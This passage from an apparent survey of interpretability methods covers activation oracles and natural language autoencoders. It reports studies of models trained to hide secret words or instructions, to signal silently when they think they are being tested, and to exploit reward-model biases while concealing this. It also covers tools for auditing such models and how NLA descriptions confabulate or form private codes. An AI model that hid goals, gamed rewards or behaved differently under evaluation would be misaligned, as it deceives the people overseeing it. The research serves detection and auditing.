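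As with activation patching on the whole residual stream, a successful swap at one layer gives little evidence about which layer computes the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that even exact agreement between a model and an algorithm under interventions may not determine where the model represents each variable.

A failed search is also ambiguous. In the equality network, rotations found no match variables at layer 3, but flexible maps did. Layer 3 might store the variables nonlinearly, or the flexible maps might have supplied them, and IIA alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

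## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

With a reader built from a language model, a researcher can ask any question about an activation and get an answer in ordinary language, whereas DAS can only find a variable the researcher already has in mind. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known readers of this type, called activation oracles.

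### From LatentQA to activation oracles

The first methods of this kind involved no training. Patchscopes, for example, inserts an activation into an ordinary language model while it processes a prompt, and the model's continuation serves as the description. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. Their data came from conversations in which the subject model was told to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate. Given activations from the conversation, the reader model had to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"

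In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field also trained a reader to describe activations that year, and showed that such a reader can interpret activations from a model other than its own. Other readers of this type were narrow, including one that answered questions only about how the subject model represented its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a single reader that could answer many kinds of questions, including kinds absent from its training.

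### How an oracle reads an activation

The oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Training leaves the copied weights alone and adjusts only a small set of extra matrices added to them, known as a LoRA adapter. Answering a question takes four steps:

1. Run the subject model on some text and save its residual-stream vectors from one layer, at one or more token positions.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder per saved vector, and the question. For three vectors from layer 18, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
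3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, after its second layer, add each saved vector to the stream at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle's remaining layers run as usual and generate an answer.

With h for the oracle's own vector at a placeholder and v for the saved vector, step 3 is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

If h = (3, 4), its length is 5, so the saved vector v is rescaled to length 5 before it is added. Both v = (0, 20) and v = (0, 2) become (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9) in either case. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of the saved activation, not its length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with the saved vector, as Pan and colleagues had done, but the vectors at the placeholders grew during training to as much as 100,000 times their normal length.

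The saved vector may come from the middle of the subject model, but it enters the oracle near the start. The oracle has to learn to interpret it there, and the layer number in the prompt helps somewhat.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions about how the assistant has been told to behave (Pan and colleagues' data) |
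| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for instance about whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came before or after the activations |

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. A third of the activations come from 25% of the way through the subject model, a third from 50% and a third from 75%. The Claude oracle differs in several ways, including that it reads only one middle layer. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle took 10 GPU hours.

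None of the three tasks involves describing what a layer does. An oracle would still answer the question "What does layer 18 do?", but its training would not have rewarded it for answering truthfully.

### Secret words and fine-tuned behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on information that appears nowhere in the text. In the secret-word test, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B was fine-tuned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without writing it. The researchers asked each copy for its word, passed the copy's activations to the oracle, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, based on the logit lens. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma.

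In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B received an encoded instruction that it had learned to follow but not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, but prompting Llama to reveal the instruction worked better than either. In a third test, the oracle had to identify the gender that a fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user had, and it was right in about 97% of cases. For each test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

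Later studies of the same word game report scores from about 20% to over 90%, depending on the subject model, the token positions and how the secret was trained into the model. The 21% score is therefore better evidence that the oracle outperformed the logit lens in one setting than of how accurate oracles are in general.

A fourth test was to identify what fine-tuning had changed. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle described the differences, and a GPT-5 agent used ten such descriptions to guess what the training had been about.

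The guesses averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, meaning the agent identified the subject area but not that the advice was bad. This score matched that of an earlier method that needs separate tuning for each task, and was slightly higher than the score from questioning the models without looking inside them. Only one of the six models behaved badly outside its subject area, so a much higher score may not have been possible.

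### What an oracle can say about layers

Researchers can choose which layer's activations an oracle reads, so they can plot its accuracy by layer, as with probes on BERT. For simple classification, Karvonen and colleagues found similar accuracy at 25%, 33%, 50%, 66% and 75% of the way through the subject model, although training had covered only three of these depths. Accuracy was much lower at 0% and 10%. Early layers may contain less of the relevant information, or the oracle may read them badly because it never trained on them. On the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles did better at 50% than at 75%.

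That preference does not hold for every model. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used the secret-word game with four subject models to test oracles on every layer, after training each oracle on the usual three depths.

| Subject model | Layers | Depths where the oracle could name the word | Accuracy at the best trained layer | Accuracy at the best layer overall |
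|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25–89% | 47% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 58–91% | 35% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 24–50% | 28% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 50–95% | 53% | 56% |

Reading Qwen3.6-27B at 50% depth, the original paper's default, would get about 6% of words right, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 words. The broad ranges clearly differ between models, but the exact peaks are less certain because each layer's accuracy comes from only 100 samples and could easily be off by several points.

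In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained new oracles for Qwen3-8B on different layers. Layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model, gave the best results of any single layer, scoring 0.025 higher than layer 18 on a benchmark where 0 is chance. They also built an oracle that reads layers 21 to 25 together, with a separate set of placeholders for each layer. This brought a gain of 0.05 and helped most with describing differences between two models.

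Reading several layers at once makes the answers slightly better but less informative about individual layers, because nobody can tell which of the five vectors an answer came from. Neighbouring layers also share much of their residual stream, so some of the gain may come from supplying the same information several times rather than from information found in only one layer. Bauer and colleagues did find that oracles generally hallucinate less when given more activations.

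If an oracle outputs the secret word most often when given activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, this shows only that the word can be decoded from that layer, as a probe's accuracy would. It doesn't show that layer 18 computes the word or that the model uses it from there. The oracle's training also affects the result, since layer 18 is one of the three layers it was trained on.

Like other strong readers, an oracle may also work out an answer itself. In its summary of the research, Anthropic, where several of the developers work, gives the example of a subject model that might represent several details about its user but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from could infer this from those details. In the worst case, according to the summary, oracles might make up plausible guesses.

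### Whether answers go beyond the text

An oracle spends most of its training predicting the tokens around an activation, so it could answer many questions by reconstructing the subject model's input and reading that text as any language model would. Researchers call this *text inversion*. Such an answer can be correct, but it shows only that the text was still recoverable from the layer.

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether readers can report what a subject model has learned, not just what is in its prompt. They fine-tuned subject models on facts about invented people, then gave them prompts that contained only a person's name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". A reader cannot find Maria's favourite food by reconstructing that prompt, so a correct answer has to come from what the subject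 model learned. LatentQA readers did only slightly better than chance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with 100 people and shuffled the facts, so that a person's country or favourite food could not be guessed from a name like Ahmed Hassan. An untrained copy of the subject model answered about 5% of the open-ended questions correctly. Oracles for the three open models answered about 14% correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The oracles therefore recovered a little of the information that was not in the text.

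It is hard to say how much the oracles could have recovered. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. The fine-tuned subject models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but were right only about 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so they may not store the facts in a robust form. They may also not retrieve someone's favourite food until a prompt asks about food. Some oracles outperformed the subject models on yes-or-no questions, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles can access information that the subject models struggle to use. If so, the facts would be decodable from the activations but unused by the subject models, at least on yes-or-no questions.

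Outside these controlled tests, the results have been less encouraging. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks unlike their training. Many of the oracles' answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, their answers were confident but made up. According to Torrielli and colleagues, about half of the free-text answers in that study were too generic to check. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes, and the oracle's general knowledge may explain others.

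Bauer and colleagues think some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to every yes-or-no question. In one test for whether the subject model was flattering its user, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But it gave "yes" a higher probability for the flattering case than for the non-flattering one in 83% of pairs, so it did detect a difference. Scores also depend on the number of activations the oracle receives. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change its mind partway through its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score is still low, but it is higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it read the full text.

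In a larger comparison, reading the transcript worked better than using an activation oracle. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested several ways to detect flattery, lying, cheating on coding tasks and other misbehaviour by Qwen3.6-27B. On the same kind of score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an outside model that read only the transcript averaged 0.828, and an activation oracle averaged 0.796. The oracle came from another group and was trained with its own recipe, so the result may not hold for every oracle.

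Oracles have also failed to recover a state that the subject model does not mention in its reasoning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They gave oracles activations from before the sign appeared, at 25%, 50% or 75% depth, and asked whether the model believed it was in a test or in real use. The oracles could not reliably predict when the sign would appear, and neither could linear probes or the Jacobian lens, so the problem may lie in the activations or the label as much as in the oracles.

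### Whether confidence tracks correctness

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues tested this on the secret-word game, where anyone can check the answer. They combined 20 words, 100 prompts for the subject model and 3 questions for the oracle to get 6,000 samples for each of the four oracles.

To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten ranges by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each range:

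calibration error = sum over ranges of [share of answers in the range × |average confidence − accuracy|]

The Gemma-2-9B oracle, for example, gave 100% confidence for nearly every answer but was right only 21.7% of the time, so its calibration error was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. A second score, separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows the range across the four oracles.

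| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability the oracle gives to "very high" when it has to choose one of five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
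| Probability of the answer when the oracle has to choose from the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracle's stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Agreement depends on how much randomness the sampling allows, but five words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting.

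Accuracy was highest when the oracle had to choose from the list of 20 words. Nearly all wrong free-text answers named none of the 20, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". On these same samples, the oracle chose the right word from the list 32–48% of the time. An oracle's failure to name something in its own words is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the activation. The same caution applies to the accuracies by layer, because Torrielli and colleagues measured them with free-text answers.

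Listing the possible answers helps only when the researcher can guess what they are. Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list and no known examples to calibrate on. Here Torrielli and colleagues recommend looking at agreement among samples and checking the most confident answers by hand.

### Concepts that a fine-tuned oracle does not report

An oracle's confidence is no help if training has taught the oracle to ignore a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle for the "leaf" copy was worse than the others at finding "leaf", even though it had practised on the model that hid the word.

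The table shows results for subject models that give hints and whose fine-tuning consisted only of the word game.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse all requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read. When Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned a copy to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Both oracles were reading the same copy, so the blind spot depends on what the oracle was trained on rather than on the model it reads.

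The ordinary oracle's 94% is good evidence that the hidden word can be recovered from the activations. Some of those answers may come from text inversion, because a model that gives hints writes clues, and an oracle could reconstruct the clues and solve them. But the ordinary oracle still did well when the subject model wrote neutral text. Linear probes on the subject models were almost perfect too, although Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the probes may have recognised each fine-tuned copy rather than the word it hid.

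Bersia and Gaintseva looked for the failure inside the oracle. Probes on layer 33 of the affected oracles could still identify the hidden word much more often than chance, but the logit lens often ranked that word far down the list of possible outputs. The gap between affected and ordinary oracles appeared in the middle layers and widened towards the end. They then removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time, and removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most. So the word reaches the oracle's later layers, but fine-tuning has changed how the oracle processes it on the way to the output.

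They do not establish why training has this effect. The oracle may have learned to treat "leaf" as background because it was present in every training example while the correct answers were about other things. The study covers one subject model, five words and a deliberately artificial kind of secret. It also adds the activations at the oracle's layer 18 rather than near the start, so the effect might differ in oracles built the usual way. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by training on the original model, but this isn't possible if the unwanted behaviour was there from the beginning.

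### Better training, repeated sampling and separate checks

The developers accept many of these criticisms, and Karvonen and Nanda both co-wrote *Building Better Activation Oracles*. One response is to improve the training data. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that variety helps. They replaced some of the questions with context prediction while keeping the total at 400,000 examples, and most results improved. Results were better still with the full million examples.

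Bauer and colleagues blame part of the vagueness on the hidden-instruction data, whose questions are often about details that the activations may not contain, which rewards guessing. They replaced these data with questions about the subject model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This makes text inversion less rewarding, but it relies on Sonnet's judgement of whether the activations contain the answer.

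The new questions raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310. Later changes, including reading five layers and doubling the strength of the added activations, raised it to 0.435. Answers became more specific and at first contained more false details, but the later changes raised the score for avoiding such details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and say that oracles still hallucinate frequently.

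A second response is to sample several answers and keep only those that recur. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 94.3% of the answers they kept were right, but they kept answers for only 19.4% of the cases. Sampling can remove unstable guesses but not mistakes that the oracle makes consistently. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their affected oracles were often confident in the wrong word, so repeated sampling might well return the same wrong word.

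The third response is to treat answers as hypotheses. In the test on fine-tuned behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues told the GPT-5 agent to form hypotheses from the oracle's descriptions and then check them by talking to the models. Anthropic's summary likewise presents oracles as a complement to methods that examine mechanisms. The main advantage of oracles is that a researcher can write a new question in seconds instead of collecting labels and training a probe.

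Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles mainly for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer, and for computation that never appears in the model's written reasoning. They say that in many other cases, reading that reasoning gives the same insight. They expect the largest improvements to come from better training tasks that need no human labels. They consider natural language autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing activations from descriptions, the most promising approach.

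## Natural language autoencoders and the reconstruction test

Activation oracles are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits their training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a reader without known answers. Their reader describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reproduces it from the compressed version, which here is text.

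Anthropic developed the method and uses it to audit Claude models before release. Other groups soon began testing whether a description that scores well is also true.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the subject model:

- The *verbaliser* gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation, rescaled to a fixed length, replaces the embedding of one token in this prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
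- The *reconstructor* gets only the description. If the activation came from layer n, the reconstructor keeps just the first n layers of the copied model. A learned affine map turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

With h for the activation, z for the description and ĥ(z) for the reconstructor's guess, training minimises

loss = average over activations and descriptions of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

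All activations are scaled to length 1 beforehand. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ [average of ‖h − average activation‖²]

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, then FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

Training has two stages. A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the subject model writes nonsense at first, because it has never received a middle layer's activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by giving both the verbaliser and the reconstructor a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote short summaries of text snippets, listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to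 produce the activation from the summary. This brought FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one earns

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those that received higher rewards than the rest of their group. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reconstruct more accurately from the same descriptions. By the end of training, FVE was 0.6–0.8.

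The loss does not require readable English. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty on KL divergence keep the descriptions readable, with the penalty holding the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries. The summaries probably also influence what the verbaliser writes about.

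Each NLA reads a single middle-to-late layer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that layer was two-thirds of the way through the model. Training a separate NLA for every layer would take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning for one layer took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Steering a model with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, so the model seemed to have chosen its rhyme before starting the second line. Earlier research had found the same kind of planning in Haiku 3.5.

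To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

Δ = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

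Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may rebuild it imperfectly. A second experiment fits the first explanation. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse" when they did the same with an NLA trained on the layer where the earlier research had located the planning. The two models differ in other ways too, so the choice of layer may not explain the different results.

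The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that named no particular answer. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the formula and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. The behaviour itself was fragile, however, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

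### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help audit a version of Haiku 3.5 that others had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its training texts described an invented University of Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding this.

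The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited known reward-model biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Auditors with neither succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

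At least 85% of audits with an NLA still failed, but the gain over other tools was large. When auditors could search only the early training texts, which contained the invented study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found.

The result depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on the layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases, but not reward models. If researchers had trained NLAs only on the later layer, they could have concluded that the model had no concept of reward-model bias.

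It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activation. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study, and the answer may have come from them instead. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, because a verbaliser that relied only on its weights should have mentioned reward models at both layers.

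### Confabulation

NLA descriptions contain many false details. For example, the description of the couplet prompt included "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such confabulations by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts. Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and checked them against the text.

Broad claims in the NLA's descriptions were more often right than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, a claim about the general subject was likely to be correct, but the claim that the text named a particular chronicle was false. Most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

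On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat with more training, although it should have fallen if true claims help reconstruction.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse trend when they retrained NLAs for three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. As FVE rose, so did the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. An index combining this share with the number of writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of claims.

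A language model given only a description from one of the released NLAs could still pick the true next 32 tokens of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Evidently, a description can contain enough correct information to identify a text even when most of its individual claims are wrong.

Lek and colleagues' measure might overstate the problem for interpretability, because it compares claims with the text rather than with the activation. A subject model could represent something that the text doesn't support, such as a mistaken guess about the author. An NLA that reported this guess would describe the activation correctly but still be counted as confabulating.

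### How a false description can score well

The reconstructor contains the first n layers of the subject model, so it can repeat much of the model's processing on any text it receives. If a description quotes the line about the carrot, the reconstructor might arrive at the rabbit rhyme even if the description doesn't mention a plan.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well activations can be reconstructed from quoted text alone. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions. Most of an NLA's reconstruction score could therefore come from conveying the recent text. NLAs do quote some of their input, though the length limit stops them from copying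 long texts in full.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started one NLA normally and another on implausible descriptions. After the full training, their FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68 respectively, but a language model judged 7.6% of the normally started NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had also lowered the normal NLA's figure, which was 21% beforehand. The reward evidently did little to favour plausible descriptions.

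Denamganaï then tested whether the reconstruction score can tell a true description from a nearly identical false one, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real chat conversations. For each conversation, Denamganaï compared the verbaliser's description of one activation with eight alternatives. Having people judge so many comparisons was impractical, so the reconstructor stood in for a human monitor. It turned each description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer in direction to the real activation won the comparison.

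| Rival descriptions | Share of comparisons won by the verbaliser's description |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other conversations | 1.00 (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one, two or four claims made false | 0.56–0.64 |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 0.48–0.51 |

With one false claim, the figure was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.73, so it may be no better than guessing. In one conversation, for example, the user wanted help with trademark compliance, and the rival description had "copyright" instead of "trademark". On average, making one claim false this way increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using another conversation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to how a claim was worded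 than to whether it was true.

The surrogate has advantages over a person because it was trained alongside the verbaliser and can compare descriptions with the real activation. Denamganaï therefore treats its performance as an upper limit on how well human monitors could do. That limit may not hold, since another way of scoring the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from reworded ones much better, though nobody has yet tried that method on false claims.

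A larger problem is the assumption that the verbaliser's own description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the "true" descriptions in the line-ups may therefore have contained false claims, and some rival descriptions may only have swapped one false claim for another. Neither version would then be expected to give a better reconstruction, which would pull the results towards 0.5. The test could understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, but only because the descriptions were unreliable.

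Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, checked individual claims without assuming that the originals were true. He changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and called a claim *grounded* if the change noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The score was

score = [cos(ĥ, h) − floor] ÷ (1 − floor)

where cos measures how closely two vectors agree in direction and the floor is its average for mismatched descriptions and activations. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded when the threshold was a drop of 0.05, and 4.2% when it was 0.02. Paraphrasing a description left its score largely intact, while masking its content words made the score collapse, so the score seems to depend on the general subject.

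The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. An ungrounded claim may also be true, because the reconstructor may not need it. Dingeto suggests that many specific facts are missing from the activation, since linear probes recovered them about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. But Qwen's next-token predictions reflected such details, so the activation can't be missing all of them.

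### Private codes

A verbaliser and its reconstructor could also learn a code in which words don't have their usual meanings. For example, the verbaliser might write "green cup" whenever the cup in a story is blue, and the reconstructor would learn to rebuild the activation for a blue cup from that text. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false.

Dingeto looked for such codes in NLAs trained on small models that processed artificial stories, where he knew every fact. The codes appeared in all five standard training runs. He then scored the same descriptions with a reconstructor trained separately. Where a code had appeared, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. The false wording therefore helped only the reconstructor that had learned the code.

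Larger NLAs show little sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the description was replaced with one from another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the reconstructor depends on word order. The false claims in these NLAs' descriptions therefore seem to come mostly from a reward that doesn't penalize them, rather than from a secret code.

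### Longer training and other rewards

Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds for each of four versions of the method. Some of their tests covered things that Qwen reports poorly when asked directly: a blogger's age, an essay writer's first language and the period when a book was written. Another covered whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen to get a question wrong. They also checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had to answer immediately.

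Every score rose sharply over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the scores for historical period and maths methods fell, although reconstruction kept improving. The scores for hints and bloggers' ages stayed about the same, while detection of secret words kept improving for most of training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information is useful to an auditor but adds little to reconstruction, so further training replaces it with information that adds more. When a score stays flat, the information may be missing from the activation.

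The descriptions contained information that Qwen had trouble reporting. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking about these attributes, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the evidence. The verbaliser might therefore have worked out some of these answers rather than finding them in the activation.

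Bazzani and Mossing made claims substantially more accurate by adding a second reward for 50 extra steps, with little loss on most other tests. Opus 4.8 rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. When they instead used this kind of reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, because vague claims are harder to prove wrong.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward itself. The standard reward can give no credit for correct but partial information. Suppose activations are equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly narrows this to right or left. A reconstructor that guesses "right" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the description, the errors would be 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the best possible result depends only on the average of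 the activations that fit the description:

lowest expected error = 2 − 2 × ‖average of the activations that fit‖

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies midway between right and up, the description "right or left" rules out up, so the reconstructor can infer that the original pointed right, and the description earns a reward. The full reward combines the results over many noise levels.

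| Subject model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: released NLA | Standard NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy from descriptions: standard / Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% / 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% / 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% / 78.4% |

Flow-NLA lowered confabulation on all three models, and other measures of usefulness changed by four points at most. But well over half the claims were still unsupported, and the new reward still doesn't check them against the text. Lek and colleagues caution that the comparison relied on automated judges and that differences in how the models were run may have contributed to the gap.

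### Training the subject model to be readable

Dingeto also tried to improve the verbaliser by rewarding grounded claims. Its score went up because it packaged its sentences differently, while the share of grounded claims did not rise. He therefore proposes changing the subject model instead, with a method called RECAP. Researchers choose some content in advance, attach small linear classifiers to one layer, and train them together with the subject model:

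loss = next-token prediction loss + w × classifiers' loss

The weight w sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep the chosen content readable at that layer. In the artificial stories, new NLAs for models trained this way almost always described the chosen content correctly, and the private codes disappeared.

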